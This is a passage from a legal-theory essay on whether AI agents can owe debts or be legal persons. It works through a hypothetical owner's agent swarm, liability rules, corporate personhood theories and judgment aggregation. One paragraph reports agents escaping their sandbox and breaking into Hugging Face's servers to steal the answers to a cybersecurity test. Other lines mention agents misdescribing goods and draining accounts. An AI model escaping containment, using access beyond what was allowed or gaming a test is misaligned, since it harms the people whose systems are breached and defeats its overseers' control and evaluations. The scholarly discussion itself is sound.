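American contract law has worked this way for a quarter century. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every state has adopted, defines an electronic agent as a program that acts without review by an individual. Two such programs can form a contract even if no human knew of their actions or read the terms. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 also upholds these contracts, as long as the program's action is legally attributable to the person to be bound. Ines therefore owes the $80,000 for parts even if she never saw the order.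 The drafters of the 1999 law anticipated programs that learn and rewrite their own instructions, and left courts free to read the definition to include them.

A Canadian case shows look-through liability for a false statement, the other claim against Ines. Air Canada's website chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could apply for a bereavement fare after travelling. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In 2024 a British Columbia tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay about 800 Canadian dollars, because it had not taken reasonable care to make sure its website was accurate.

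California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the alleged harm autonomously. Defendants can still dispute causation, argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm, or argue that someone else was at fault. Ines, for example, could still argue that she had taken every reasonable precaution against false descriptions.

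The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product, so its manufacturer is liable for harm from a defect even without fault. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. A court can consider a product's ability to keep learning after sale when deciding whether it is defective, and the manufacturer remains liable for updates under its control. A firm that substantially modifies a product takes on a manufacturer's liability. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can claim against the importer. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect or the causal link once the victim has shown that it is likely.

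The directive would still not help the buyer who lost $50,000 on Ines's machine, because it compensates individuals for death, injury, damage to private property and loss of personal data, but not for purely financial loss. It also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, although a company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for it. The European Commission proposed a companion directive on AI to make fault-based claims easier, but abandoned it in 2025, so national law still governs those claims.

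### Who pays when everyone was careful

All these laws leave a gap when software causes harm even though everyone took care and the product had no defect. Beckers and Teubner (2023), in *Responsibility for Algorithmic Misconduct*, argue that this gap takes three forms and that a different party should pay in each.

| What caused the harm | Example | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| One algorithm carrying out a delegated task | A trading computer loses a client's money | The user who delegated the task |
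| People and software working too closely to separate | Journalists and their software accuse an innocent person | The central firm, usually the producer, which then recovers shares from the others |
| Many algorithms reacting to one another | The 2010 "flash crash" on US markets | A fund that the industry finances and a regulator runs |

K1, a real trading computer, scanned online sources for investors' mood to predict US stock futures. On 14 February 2018 it lost more than $20 million through a stop-loss order, which sells automatically when a price falls to a set level. The client, a Hong Kong tycoon named Li, sued the broker, Costa, for $23 million. Beckers and Teubner would treat K1 much as the law treats an employee. If Costa had contracted to manage Li's portfolio and delegated the work to K1, Costa would be liable for K1's breaches of that contract, even if he had been careful himself.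 Beckers and Teubner reject strict liability here because it would make a broker pay even for lawful trades that went badly.

The journalists' case is partly fictional and borrows details from the Panama Papers investigation into offshore companies. Software sorts a mass of leaked documents, reporters check the results, and the story wrongly accuses someone, although the software ran as designed and the reporters did their job. Beckers and Teubner attribute the wrong to the association of people and software as a whole, so the victim doesn't have to prove whose contribution was at fault. The association owns nothing, so the victim sues its hub, either the news organisation or the software's producer. The hub can then recover from the other participants according to how much each controlled and gained.

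Prosecutors blamed the flash crash on a trader who placed false orders to mislead other traders' algorithms. Beckers and Teubner accept that the trick set off the crash, but attribute most of the damage to similarly programmed algorithms that reinforced one another too quickly for any human to intervene. They would charge the users and producers of trading algorithms a small market-access fee, based on market share, to finance a fund. A regulator would use the fund to compensate victims, but only where the interacting algorithms had broken a law or trading rule, since ordinary volatility should not give rise to a claim. The regulator could also order firms to slow their systems down, much as the American Superfund programme makes polluters clean up.

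Beckers and Teubner are not aggregate theorists. They criticise economists for recognising only individuals, and they would give an algorithm such as K1 partial legal capacity, enough to perform or breach its principal's contracts, though they do not derive that status from the technology alone. But K1 would own and pay nothing. Its capacity would exist so that Costa could be liable, and in all three cases the money comes from people and firms.

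The scheme handles copies well. Ines delegated the buying and selling, so she would pay for a wrong by any of her 20 instances, and nobody would need to count them. If her agent and those of 500 other firms together drove up the price of bearings by breaking a trading rule, and nobody could trace the breach to any one agent, the fund would pay. Every defendant would prefer the fund, since it costs them only a fee. Beckers and Teubner allow for this by opening the fund only when neither of the other rules applies. Even so, a firm with thousands of agents would have good reason to make its logs hard to read.

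Beckers and Teubner's rule for delegated tasks is harder to defend when thousands of users run the same model. The user pays alone, having taken the risk of delegating, and the developer is liable only for defective products. Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026) summarises an argument by Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank that a single defect in a shared model can cause harm through every entity running on it at once. The developer's incentives then matter most, yet under current rules the developer bears only a small fraction of the harm. No single user can repair the model. It would be better to let the victim sue the user and the user recover from the developer, as they already allow among the participants in the journalists' case.

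### Whether liability for people deters enough

Liability should make harm less likely as well as compensate for it, and Arbel and colleagues argue that liability for humans alone will often fail to do so. They imagine that a Wal-Mart employee goes on a murderous rampage and the law can hold only Wal-Mart liable. Sometimes Wal-Mart should pay, for instance if a manager ordered the killing or the company ignored warnings when it hired the man. But usually the company cannot learn of the plan or watch every employee all day. The employee knows the plan and can easily prevent the murder by not committing it, so the law needs a way to threaten him directly.

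On their account, the owner of an AI agent is in Wal-Mart's position. Even careful owners do not fully know what goals training has given the agent or how it will interpret a request. They could review each of its decisions, but the effort would cancel the benefit of having an agent.

An aggregate theorist can reply that liability can influence owners even when they cannot foresee the particular harm. An owner who must pay for every wrong the agent commits, careless or not, will think about which model to use, how much money to entrust to it and whether to run it at all. An insurer can set a premium from the record of similar agents without predicting what any one of them will do. Gervais and Nay favour mandatory insurance, pooled funds or liability for the whole enterprise where fault is unrealistic to prove. A rule like AB 316, which leaves the foreseeability argument open, does not create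 this incentive. But liability for every wrong will also lead some people to give up agents that would have done no harm.

Owners also have more control over software than Wal-Mart has over its staff. They can withhold the payment tool, cap the agent's spending or require approval for unusual purchases. Riedl (2025) argues in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* that ordinary software architecture, particularly the separation of client programs from the servers they call, addresses several of the feared harms, arguably more strongly than the law disciplines a human agent. But such controls can fail even when experts apply them. Pearson's *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents* recounts how OpenAI's agents escaped their sandbox in July 2026 and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. OpenAI had both built and used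 the agents, so it would have been an obvious defendant, but the prospect of liability had not prevented the break-in.

The Wal-Mart analogy also assumes that an agent responds to a threat as an employee does. Rajagopalan disagrees, and Pearson quotes her claim that "only humans respond to the incentives the law creates". Arbel and colleagues think that an agent which needs money to pursue its goals will respond to losing it. If Rajagopalan is right, the analogy gives no reason to sue the agent, and the law can influence only its owners.

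Thousands of people run OpenClaw, an open-source agent, with the same default settings and the same ordinary care. Pearson also asks whether it is fair for luck alone to decide who is liable when one of those agents drains a stranger's bank account. Insurance is a reasonable answer, since every owner pays a small premium and no owner faces the whole loss.

The reply is weakest where nobody can find the owner. Rajagopalan sorts agents into those that one firm builds and deploys, those with a separate but known developer and deployer, and those with no identifiable developer or deployer. She tests agency law, products liability, enterprise liability, negligence and strict liability against each group, and finds that all five fail for the last group because there is no one to hold responsible. An agent can end up in that group in ordinary ways, as when someone releases it on purpose, its owner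 dies, or a chain of sub-agents grows so long that no one can connect the last to whoever started the first.

Rajagopalan's remedy borrows from the rules for ships, aircraft, drones, driverless cars and lorries. It has six layers: registration, identification, verification, financial responsibility, traceability throughout an agent's life, and suspension. An agent that cannot show a registration would be presumed unlawful, like a ship without a nationality, and any compliant provider could refuse to serve it. Kevin Werbach's *Agents, Inc* also concludes that tort, contract and agency law cannot close the gap alone, and proposes registering agents. Aggregate theory thus needs a register, much as concession theory does, but an entry in Rajagopalan's would record which existing person has to answer for an agent rather than create a new person.

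That person may have nothing. An agent with money of its own could pay someone to open an account and act as its front. The victims would find a human being behind the agent, as the theory predicts, and could sue him for whatever he had, though Pearson doubts that this would be much.

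## Real-entity theory: the law should recognise agents that already exist

So far, Ines's creditors could seek their $130,000 from a company she registered or from Ines herself. Under real-entity theory, the purchasing agent itself could be the debtor, even though nobody registered it. If the agent already acts as a unit, with its own aims and a settled way of reaching decisions, then it is already the kind of thing that can owe money, and registration would only record that fact.

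Few company lawyers now hold the theory in that strong form. Some recent scholarship supports a more modest version, in which organisations are real and company law developed around them, but they still have to incorporate to become legal persons. Defenders of either version have to show that a group can be an actor in addition to its members. The best argument for this is about voting, so it applies to a swarm of AI instances with hardly any adjustment.

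### From Gierke's organism to French's flow chart

The German jurist Otto von Gierke studied medieval guilds, towns and fellowships. The English legal historian Frederic William Maitland, who translated part of that work in 1900, summed up Gierke's central idea that a fellowship was a living organism and "a real person, with body and members and a will ...", rather than a piece of the state's machinery or a collective name for individuals.

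Maitland's best argument doesn't depend on groups being organisms. In a 1903 lecture he imagined a creditor who holds the bonds of an invented state called Nusquamia, and asked who owes the money. No individual Nusquamian owes a share of it, and it is hard to restate the debt as duties of particular living people. Yet everyone understands the statement that Nusquamia owes it. An aggregate theorist can reply that the restatement may still be possible, since certain officials must pay certain sums out of certain taxes. However, the debt stays the same when those officials are replaced every few years.

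Gindis (2009), in *From Fictions and Aggregates to Real Entities*, calls real-entity theory a forgotten view that dominated debate around 1900. The American philosopher Peter French revived it in 1979, basing it on how companies make decisions instead of on biology. He argued that a company has an internal decision structure, which consists of a chart of who reports to whom and who decides what, and rules for recognising a decision as the company's. His example was Gulf Oil joining a uranium cartel. Junior executives write reports, departments add their positions, and three senior executives vote. French held that if the vote follows the procedure and fits company policy, Gulf Oil has joined the cartel for its own reasons, even if one of the three executives voted for private reasons.

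French concluded that firms are "full-fledged" moral persons. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Business Ethics*, others treated such talk as a metaphor or as shorthand for certain people who work in the firm.

An AI agent easily passes French's test. Ines's harness can specify which purchases need approval and how much one instance may spend, in more detail than most companies do. This is a reason to require more than French did, because a vending machine also has a fixed procedure for turning a coin into a sale.

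### Three instances take a vote

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit require more of an agent. List's *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021) sets out three conditions. An agent must have states that represent how things are, other states that encode its goals, and the ability to act on its surroundings to pursue those goals in line with what it believes. For example, someone who wants tea and believes there is some in the kitchen goes to the kitchen.

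List thinks we have provisional grounds for crediting a group with states such as goals when nobody can explain its conduct without them. Economists treat a firm as a single player with goals, and Cold War scholars treated the United States and the Soviet Union the same way. The pedestrians on a street at a given moment don't qualify. Workers on strike don't either, because the individual strikers are still the ones acting.

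A vote among three instances of an agent shows that a group's belief can't always be just the majority belief of its members, though a sceptic will say it is. Suppose Ines asks three instances of her agent whether to buy a used lathe. All three accept her rule that they should buy it if the seller is reliable and the price is fair, and otherwise shouldn't.

| | P: the seller is reliable | Q: the price is fair | P and Q: buy |
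|---|---|---|---|
| Instance 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Instance 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Instance 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's answers are inconsistent even though each instance's answers are consistent. If the harness reports the majority view on every question, Ines gets a report that the seller is reliable, the price is fair, and she should not buy, even though her rule is to buy when both conditions hold.

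The puzzle comes from courts. *Judgment aggregation* (List, 2012) describes three judges who must decide whether a defendant had a contractual duty not to do something, whether he did it, and so whether he is liable. With the same opinions, he wins if the judges vote on liability and loses if they vote on the other two questions.

A cleverer voting rule does not help. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, proved that no rule can meet four demands at once when the group faces questions connected in this way:

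- The rule works for any combination of consistent individual views.
- Its results are consistent and settle every question.
- It gives every voter equal weight.
- It decides each statement by the votes on that statement alone, and by the same standard for all statements.

With three voters the proof is short. The last two demands mean that only the number of votes for a statement can matter. In the table, P has two votes and "not P" has one, and the group must accept exactly one of them. So the group must accept either every statement with two votes or every statement with one. If it accepts those with two, it accepts P, Q and "not both", which is a contradiction. If it accepts those with one, it accepts "not P", "not Q" and "P and Q", which is also a contradiction.

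A group that wants to be consistent therefore has to give something up. It can let one member decide everything. It can also vote only on P and Q and let those results determine the purchase, but then the agent buys the lathe although two of its three instances advised against it. Pettit argues in *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (2003) that any group with lasting purposes runs into this problem over time. A political party votes in March not to raise taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September, a majority may want to spend more on schools too. To keep its word, the party has to let the earlier votes settle the matter, whatever its members now prefer.

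Whether a swarm is a group agent depends largely on how the harness combines its instances' votes. If the harness only counts votes question by question, the results need not reflect any single view. If it derives conclusions from premises and requires later votes to fit earlier commitments, the swarm can reach a position that most of its instances reject, and List and Pettit would have grounds to look for a group agent. In many swarms, one lead instance assigns the work and makes the decision. This keeps the swarm consistent, but only because its view is that of one member.

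If 20 identical copies never disagree, every vote is 20 to 0, and the result is consistent whenever a single copy is. The group's view is then the same as each member's, so the voting argument gives no reason to suppose that there is a group agent in addition to the copies. List and Pettit's argument applies only when members differ. A unanimous vote of identical copies is also no better evidence about the lathe than one copy's opinion. In practice copies do differ, since a model's output usually involves some chance and each instance has seen different messages. In April, for example, only one of Ines's 20 instances misdescribed the machine.

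Alexander and Morley (2021) challenge this argument in *Accounting for groups*. They examined how a powerful international regulatory board reached its judgments and found that it broke each of List and Pettit's conditions, in ways they could explain by looking at individual members. A group agent that seems irreducible may therefore turn out to be reducible once someone studies its deliberations closely. This should be easier to check for a swarm than for a board, because the operator can log every message. If the log shows that instance 1 persuaded instance 3 to change its mind about the seller, an investigator has little need to assume a group mind to explain the purchase.

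### Routines that outlast the people

Voting is a small part of what most organisations do. Eva Micheler, a company law scholar at the London School of Economics, bases her version of real-entity theory on the routines of ordinary work, in a 2021 book and a 2025 paper with Jenkin Chim.

The argument starts from the observation that people behave differently when they act for an organisation. Micheler and Chim cite a 1977 experiment by the sociologist Lynne Zucker, in which volunteers in a dark room estimated how far a point of light had moved. The movement was an optical illusion. Volunteers who believed they were working within an organisation stuck more closely to the estimates they had been given and passed them on more faithfully to the next person.

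People who work together also develop shared routines, procedures and a culture, which Micheler and Chim call organisational structure. Newcomers learn it and later teach it to others, so it persists while shareholders, directors and employees come and go. A study of 53 semiconductor firms found that a founder's initial strategy tended to last. Diane Vaughan traced the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger to a culture at NASA in which staff came to treat signs of danger as normal, rather than to any one person's misconduct.

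Nobody can see or touch such a structure, but Micheler and Chim call it real in its consequences because it leads people to do things they would not otherwise do.

Their evidence also suggests that written values can be a poor guide to conduct. A study of the 25 largest European banks linked scandals to problems known in many parts of a bank, often including the board, even though the banks had adopted values such as integrity and fairness. An identity file that lists honesty among an agent's values deserves the same suspicion until someone has observed how the agent behaves when selling machines.

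### The organisation and its legal vehicle

Bainbridge holds that only people act, and he accuses real-entity theorists of mistaking an abstraction for a thing. Micheler and Chim agree with him that organisations act only through human beings. They also drop Gierke's comparison of an organisation to a body and its members, because directors do not move their staff as a brain moves fingers. They dispute the claim that a company is only a set of contracts. Two parties can usually end a contract by agreeing to, whereas shareholders who want to end a company have to wind it up and take it off the register. Illegality or fraud normally makes a contract void, but a company tainted by either exists until someone winds it up. Companies are also liable for accidents and crimes, even when the victim had no contract with anyone involved.

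These points count heavily against a pure contract theory but less against the view that personhood is a convenience, because a legislature can grant personhood for convenience and still impose winding-up rules to protect creditors.

Watson objected that companies begin with registration, even shelf companies that have never done anything. Micheler and Chim answer by separating the organisation, which is a social fact, from the company, which is a legal vehicle that suits organisations. They compare the vehicle to a chair, which is made for sitting but can also be stood on. A shelf company is a similar secondary use. Watson also sees a fund as the core of a company. Micheler and Chim point out that an English company can start with a pound of capital or less, but must always have a shareholder and a director. Someone who only wanted to hold a fund could use a trust.

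With this reply, the theory still explains company law, but it no longer helps Ines's creditors. If legal personality comes from incorporation, her unregistered agent owes nothing, however real it is. English partnerships confirm that existing in fact isn't enough, because they arise without registration but the law doesn't treat them as separate persons.

Scotland is the better precedent for the strong theory. A Scottish partnership is a legal person without registering, so the law there recognises an entity that the partners created simply by trading together. The partners must still pay the firm's debts if it cannot. However, Micheler and Chim note that it is unclear whether the partnership's personality survives a change in its members. An AI agent whose model and instances change every few months would face the same problem with each change.

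### What would persist in an AI agent

An agent's persona, memory, tools and procedures are the most obvious candidates for its structure. Ines's agent has a name and a manner that suppliers recognise, notes on who delivered late, access to an account, and perhaps a rule that it must get three quotes before ordering. When she replaced branch B's model in June, the new model could use all this and carry on, much as a new employee works from a manual and a shared drive.

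By Micheler's standard, the files amount to a structure if they change what the newcomer does. Someone could test that by giving the same model the same order with and without them. Some of the structure may also lie in the weights, since a replacement model arrives with habits from its own training, as if a company had hired an entire staff from another firm on one day. (Whether the agent is the weights, the instance or the persona is a separate choice.)

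Micheler's theory does not extend easily to an organisation made up only of software. Her evidence concerns how people adapt to one another, and the organisations she describes act through people. The theory fits a firm that employs a thousand AI agents alongside ten people. A company run entirely by software may be a use that company law permits but was not designed for.

List's account has no such limit. He argues that agency can run on biological, electronic or social "hardware", and that group agents are AI systems that run on the social kind. He also thinks that an AI system can be more independent of people than a company is. People make up a company, so it cannot act unless some of them do, whereas they only cause an AI system to exist, and it may need little or nothing from them once it is running.

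The case for holding such entities responsible rests on harms for which no individual seems responsible. List's example is the Herald of Free Enterprise, a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the ferry company, yet the courts held no one responsible to a degree that matched the disaster. *Group Responsibility* (List 2019) argues that treating a company as responsible in its own right can fill such gaps, and List's 2021 article extends the argument to AI systems that cause harm even though their makers and users were careful.

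List argues that an entity is fit to be held responsible only if it can judge its choices as right or wrong and respond to that judgment, has the information it needs to do so, and controls which option it takes. The need to fill a responsibility gap is not enough, since nobody blames a hurricane for the damage it does. Some companies meet this standard because they have compliance departments and ethics committees, and outsiders can challenge them with reasons. List proposes that regulators allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if the system, or a legal representative who takes over responsibility, meets the same standard, with assets or insurance if necessary.

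List, the leading advocate of the parallel between companies and AI, does not accept the strong theory's claim that the law must recognise every agent that exists. He thinks a legislature should grant an AI system legal personhood only if doing so serves those who matter in their own right, chiefly human beings. In 2021 he suspected that it would not while AI systems had limited autonomy, but he allowed that greater capabilities could change the answer.

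*Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List, objects that requiring moral AI is too onerous, given the technical difficulties and the other ways of checking an AI system's quality. It adds that transferring liability plausibly fills a gap only where there are independent grounds for holding a group responsible. Philosophers have since turned to groups that mix humans and AI systems. The programme for *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency*, a July 2025 workshop at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, includes a talk by David Storrs-Fox on whether such a group can be blameworthy. Ines and her 20 instances may be one, which would make her both a member of the debtor and its owner.

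### A structure that one person can rewrite

A company's structure is hard to change because it depends on people, who can object to a new policy, quietly ignore it, resign over it, or describe the old one in court. The sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman attributed much of an organisation's inertia to this resistance, since most reorganisations take power away from some department. Micheler and Chim think that changing a culture takes considerable time, motivation and collaboration. Ines, by contrast, can use a text editor to delete the three-quotes rule and the memory of the March order in a morning, after which no instance will have any trace of either.

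In 2019, Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä, whom List names as opponents, made the related argument that even a robot with every capacity that responsibility requires would lack autonomy, because of how its makers had produced it. List compares designers to parents, who shape a child but do not normally answer for what the adult does. This is a good reply to Hakli and Mäkelä, since outside influences shape everyone's character. But the comparison fails in Ines's case, because parents cannot delete a debt from a grown daughter's memory.

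Exact duplication is another problem for real-entity theory. Companies copy their routines, for example when a chain opens another branch, and the economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter compared routines to genes for that reason. But much of a firm's know-how is tacit, which makes it hard for outsiders to reproduce. An agent's files lack this protection and can be copied exactly, and a theory that locates the entity in its structure gives no reason to prefer one copy to another.

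One reply is that a company can be legally separate even from a person who fully controls it. In *Lee v Lee's Air Farming* (1960), Lee was the company's controlling shareholder, sole director and chief pilot, and could have rewritten all its policies. After he died in a crash, the Privy Council held that the company had employed him, so his widow could claim workers' compensation. But the company was separate from Lee because it was registered and the law gave registration that effect, so the reply supports concession theory more than real-entity theory.

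A better reply treats independence as a matter of degree that people can investigate. An operator can make an agent's structure hard to alter, for instance by requiring a second party's consent to any change in its instructions or by placing its account with a trustee. List mentions a proposal for an "ethical black box", a recorder like an aircraft's, which would let investigators reconstruct how a system reached a decision. If the operator cannot erase that record, it serves some of the same purpose as employees' memories. Training also makes an agent a little more resistant to its operator, since many models decline instructions to deceive a customer, although the operator can swap such a model for a more compliant one. An agent with all these protections might be harder for one person to remake than a small family company. Ines's agent has none of them, so on this test it is not independent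 of her.

If independence were enough to move the debts from Ines to the agent, the test would give operators a reason to make their agents harder to correct, since that would strengthen their case for not paying. A legislature that wanted to recognise agents on this basis could follow Scottish partnership law, under which the firm owes the debts but the partners must pay what it cannot.

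## The view that no theory of the corporation settles the matter

As the Scottish partnership illustrates, being a legal person does not determine who ultimately pays an entity's debts. The American philosopher John Dewey took a similar view of corporations in *The Historic Background of Corporate Legal Personality* (1926). He proposed that lawyers use "person" for any unit that bears rights and duties, and infer nothing more from the word. He saw no more reason to argue that a company must have the properties of a human being than that a dry wine must have the properties of dry solids. On this view, a court or legislature should ask which rights and duties to give something, and what would follow from doing so.

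### How each theory came to serve both sides

Dewey's evidence was historical. Pope Innocent IV, a strong defender of papal power, declared religious houses fictional persons. Since a religious house had no soul to excommunicate, the penalty fell on each member individually. Centuries later the same idea helped business companies, because a company without a soul could not be guilty of a wrong, and its shareholders changed too often for anyone to pursue them. Rulers of the new national states used concession theory against rival guilds and religious orders, but a generous charter could also give a company very wide powers.

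Supporters and opponents of trade unions both used real-entity theory to argue that unions were real persons, supporters to raise the unions' standing and opponents to reach their funds. In the *Taff Vale* case of 1901, which Dewey mentions, the House of Lords let a railway company sue a union in its own name, and the union had to pay £23,000 in damages. In 1906 Parliament gave unions immunity from such suits, which did not require deciding what a union was.

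One of Dewey's examples is awkward for aggregate theory. Under the old common law a married woman could not make contracts. Suppose several married women had formed a corporation. Dewey doubted that even a firm believer in the theory would conclude that the corporation could not make contracts either. A group may therefore have a legal power that every member lacks, and the fact that no single instance of Ines's agent can owe money does not settle whether a registered body of them could. (The parallel is imperfect, because the wives were legal persons for some other purposes.)

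This history shows that lawyers can adapt each theory to suit a client, but the theories can still affect the outcome of a case. If no statute covers the case, a judge who accepts concession theory will charge Ines, while a judge who accepts the strong real-entity theory might charge the agent. But a legislature could reverse either result, and neither theory determines whether it should.

Dewey also considered the objection that if a legal person needs no particular nature, molecules, trees or tables could be made persons too. He answered that some things act differently, or have different effects, depending on whether they have rights and duties, whereas trees and molecules would carry on as before. Trees are now a weaker example, because making a natural thing a legal person can change how people behave. New Zealand's Whanganui River flows as it did before it became a legal person, but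 the people around it now have to deal with its guardians. Under Dewey's test, the case for making an AI agent a legal person depends on the factual question of whether the agent, or the people who run it, would behave differently if it could owe money.

### American courts: sometimes the members, sometimes the company

Federal courts in the United States can hear a lawsuit between citizens of different states, so judges had to decide whether a company is a citizen. In 1809 the Supreme Court looked to the citizenship of a bank's members. In 1844 it treated a railroad as a citizen of the state that had chartered it. Ten years later, in *Marshall v. Baltimore & Ohio Railroad*, it went back to the members' citizenship, but presumed that all the shareholders were citizens of the chartering state, whether or not they were. The federal courts could therefore hear the case, as they could have under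 the 1844 theory. CELDF's *Corporate Rights bestowal chronology* (2015), compiled by a campaign group, reproduces a later description of the presumption as a fiction that lasted over a century.

Judges usually cite *Santa Clara County v. Southern Pacific Railroad* (1886) for the rule that companies are persons under the Fourteenth Amendment, whose equal protection clause promises every person the equal protection of the laws. California let most property owners, but not railroads, deduct their mortgages from the taxable value of their property. In a companion case in 1882, Justice Stephen Field had sided with the railroad by looking through the corporation to its members. He reasoned that they should not lose the amendment's protection by joining a corporation. The Supreme Court gave no reason for applying the clause to corporations. Before the lawyers began, Chief Justice Morrison Waite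 announced that all the justices thought the clause applied to these corporations and did not wish to hear argument about it. The court reporter printed the remark at the head of the case. The Court decided for the railroad because state officials had wrongly included fences in the assessment, and its opinion did not address the constitutional question.

By 1949 the rule was so settled that the U.S. Supreme Court used it in *Wheeling Steel Corp. v. Glander* to strike down an Ohio tax on out-of-state companies. Justice William Douglas complained in dissent that the 1886 decision had offered no history, logic or reason for it.

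Critics often blame corporate personhood for more recent decisions too, as *Corporate Person-hood and Constitutional Rights for Corporations* reports, but the opinions rely on it less than this criticism suggests. In *Citizens United* (2010), a non-profit company wanted to distribute a film attacking Hillary Clinton during the primaries. Justice Anthony Kennedy's majority opinion protected the company as an association of citizens, and reasoned that political speech is no less valuable to the public when a corporation pays for it. Justice John Paul Stevens's dissent was closer to concession theory, since it stressed the advantages that the law gives companies, such as limited liability and perpetual life.

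In *Burwell v. Hobby Lobby* (2014), Justice Samuel Alito used both approaches in one opinion. The owners of a chain of craft stores objected on religious grounds to covering certain contraceptives in the company's health plan. Alito counted the company as a person under a religious-freedom statute because federal law generally defines the word to include corporations. But he justified giving the company religious liberty on the ground that this would protect its owners' freedom. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg replied that the owners had escaped personal responsibility for the company's obligations by incorporating, and asked why the legal separation between them and the company should hold only when it suited them.

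Kim, in *The Contradictory Corporate Concept*, finds the same inconsistency across American law, which gives companies limited liability as persons separate from their members and speech rights as associations of those members. The historians Lamoreaux and Novak point out, however, that American corporations never held the full rights of human beings. In *Hale v. Henkel* (1906), for instance, the Supreme Court let a company object to an unreasonable search but not claim the privilege against self-incrimination.

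A firm that runs AI agents would face the same temptation as Hobby Lobby's owners. It could call the agent a separate party when asked to pay for what the agent did, and part of itself when the police ask for the agent's messages. Kurki thinks the theories can coexist if lawyers use them for different jobs. Someone can believe that companies really exist as groups and also that any constitutional rights companies have come from their shareholders. Those beliefs are consistent, but a self-interested litigant could still pick whichever theory helps its case unless the law settles in advance which theory governs which question.

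### Cohen and Hart on the wrong question

Felix Cohen, an American legal philosopher, thought judges created much of this confusion by asking questions that nobody could answer. Hasnas, in *Where Is Felix Cohen When We Need Him?*, calls Cohen's 1935 article perhaps the most entertaining ever to appear in a law review. In it, Cohen criticized, among other cases, a New York judgment about a Pennsylvania coal company with a sales office in New York. To decide whether a plaintiff could sue the company there, the court asked whether the company was in the state. Cohen remarked that nobody has ever seen a corporation. He wanted the court to discuss how hard it is for plaintiffs to sue far from home and how costly it is for companies to defend themselves in many states.

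It is easy to make the same mistake about software. An agent may run on servers in Oregon, Dublin and Singapore at once, and finding out where it "really" is would not help a judge decide which country's courts can most fairly hear a supplier's claim.

H. L. A. Hart made a related point in 1953, in the lecture where he reported the supposed death of the debate. He used the example of a trick in a card game, which we explain by giving the rules under which the player who puts down the highest of four cards has "taken a trick", not by pointing to an object that the word names. Hart recommended treating "corporation" the same way, by asking when the law accepts a sentence such as "Smith & Co. owes White £10" instead of asking what thing Smith & Co. is. *H. L. A. Hart (1907-1992)*, an essay by the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, describes this criticism of the preoccupation with definitions as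 the lecture's major theme.

In Ines's case, no current law makes the sentence "the agent owes the supplier $80,000" true. A legislature could make it true whenever an order carries a registered signature, the parts have arrived and nobody has paid. It would not need a theory of what the agent is to do this.

### Personhood in pieces

Kurki develops this approach by listing the abilities and burdens that make up legal personhood. He compares this bundle to ownership, which also consists of many separable rights. Besides the items that matter for debts, the bundle includes protection of life and body and immunity from being owned. No single item is essential. A medieval outlaw, for example, lost the protections of a person without becoming anyone's property.

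The powers also come in degrees. In Finland, a 12-year-old can refuse a change of religious affiliation, a 15-year-old can change affiliation with the written consent of whoever has custody, and an adult decides alone. Kurki grades the possible powers of an AI system in a similar way. Its contracts might count as the owner's, as its own but cancellable by the owner, or as fully independent. He grades its responsibility for harm separately.

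In *People and Persons* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), Eric Orts, a professor at the Wharton School, marked the centenary of Dewey's article. Orts uses "people" for members of the human species and "persons" for artificial entities with rights. Lawyers who blur the two may give companies rights that belong to people, as he thinks the Supreme Court did in *Citizens United*. He would extend personhood to forests, rivers and some old trees, but not to AI systems, partly because they contain no living human beings, only the residue of what people have said and made. That reason fits badly with Dewey because it makes legal status depend on what a thing consists of. It also applies to trees, which contain no human beings either. His other reason is the kind Dewey asked for. Orts considers the technology dangerous and wants its producers and users to share strict liability, similar to the common-law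 liability of people who keep dangerous animals.

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues at Google DeepMind are more willing to make AI systems persons. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) defines personhood as an "addressable bundle of obligations", meaning a set of rights and responsibilities attached to a stable name through which others can reach the holder. The paper takes the idea of unbundling from the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who found that communities divide up property rights to suit local conditions, so that someone may use a piece of land but not sell it. An AI system could likewise be subject to sanctions without having the right to vote. The contents of the bundle would depend on the setting. A family might want an AI trained on a dead grandmother's diaries and messages to be legally protected from deletion, but that AI has no need to trade. If a trading agent's owner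 has died, creditors need a way to reach the agent's money.

Their model for the trading agent is the ship. Under maritime law, a claimant can sue the vessel itself, and if the owner does not appear, a court can have it sold to pay the judgment. An agent would be harder to seize and sell than a ship, because its files may sit on five servers and a buyer might get an equivalent agent for nothing. Leibo and colleagues make a better suggestion, that the court seize the agent's registered title, meaning its permission to operate in the economy. That works only if businesses refuse to deal with agents that lack a title.

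Leibo and colleagues doubt that requiring a human sponsor for every agent would be enough, since a sponsor may argue that the harm was unforeseeable or may be impossible to find. The kind of strict liability Orts favours would remove the first defence, so Leibo and colleagues' case for giving the agent a status of its own depends on cases where the sponsor can't be found, the same gap that Rajagopalan identified.

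### A limited status for Ines's agent

Suppose, all the same, that a legislature offered Ines's agent a limited status. It might contain the following.

| Right or duty | In the bundle? | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Answering lawsuits under a registered name | Yes | The buyer can sue without finding the instance that misdescribed the machine |
| Holding a $60,000 deposit with a trustee | Yes | The money stays put when Ines forks the agent |
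| Making contracts | Alone up to $50,000; above that with Ines's approval | She would have had to approve the $80,000 order |
| Continued existence | No | Ines can delete both branches, but the trustee keeps the deposit until the claims are settled |
| Immunity from being owned | No | Ines can sell the agent |

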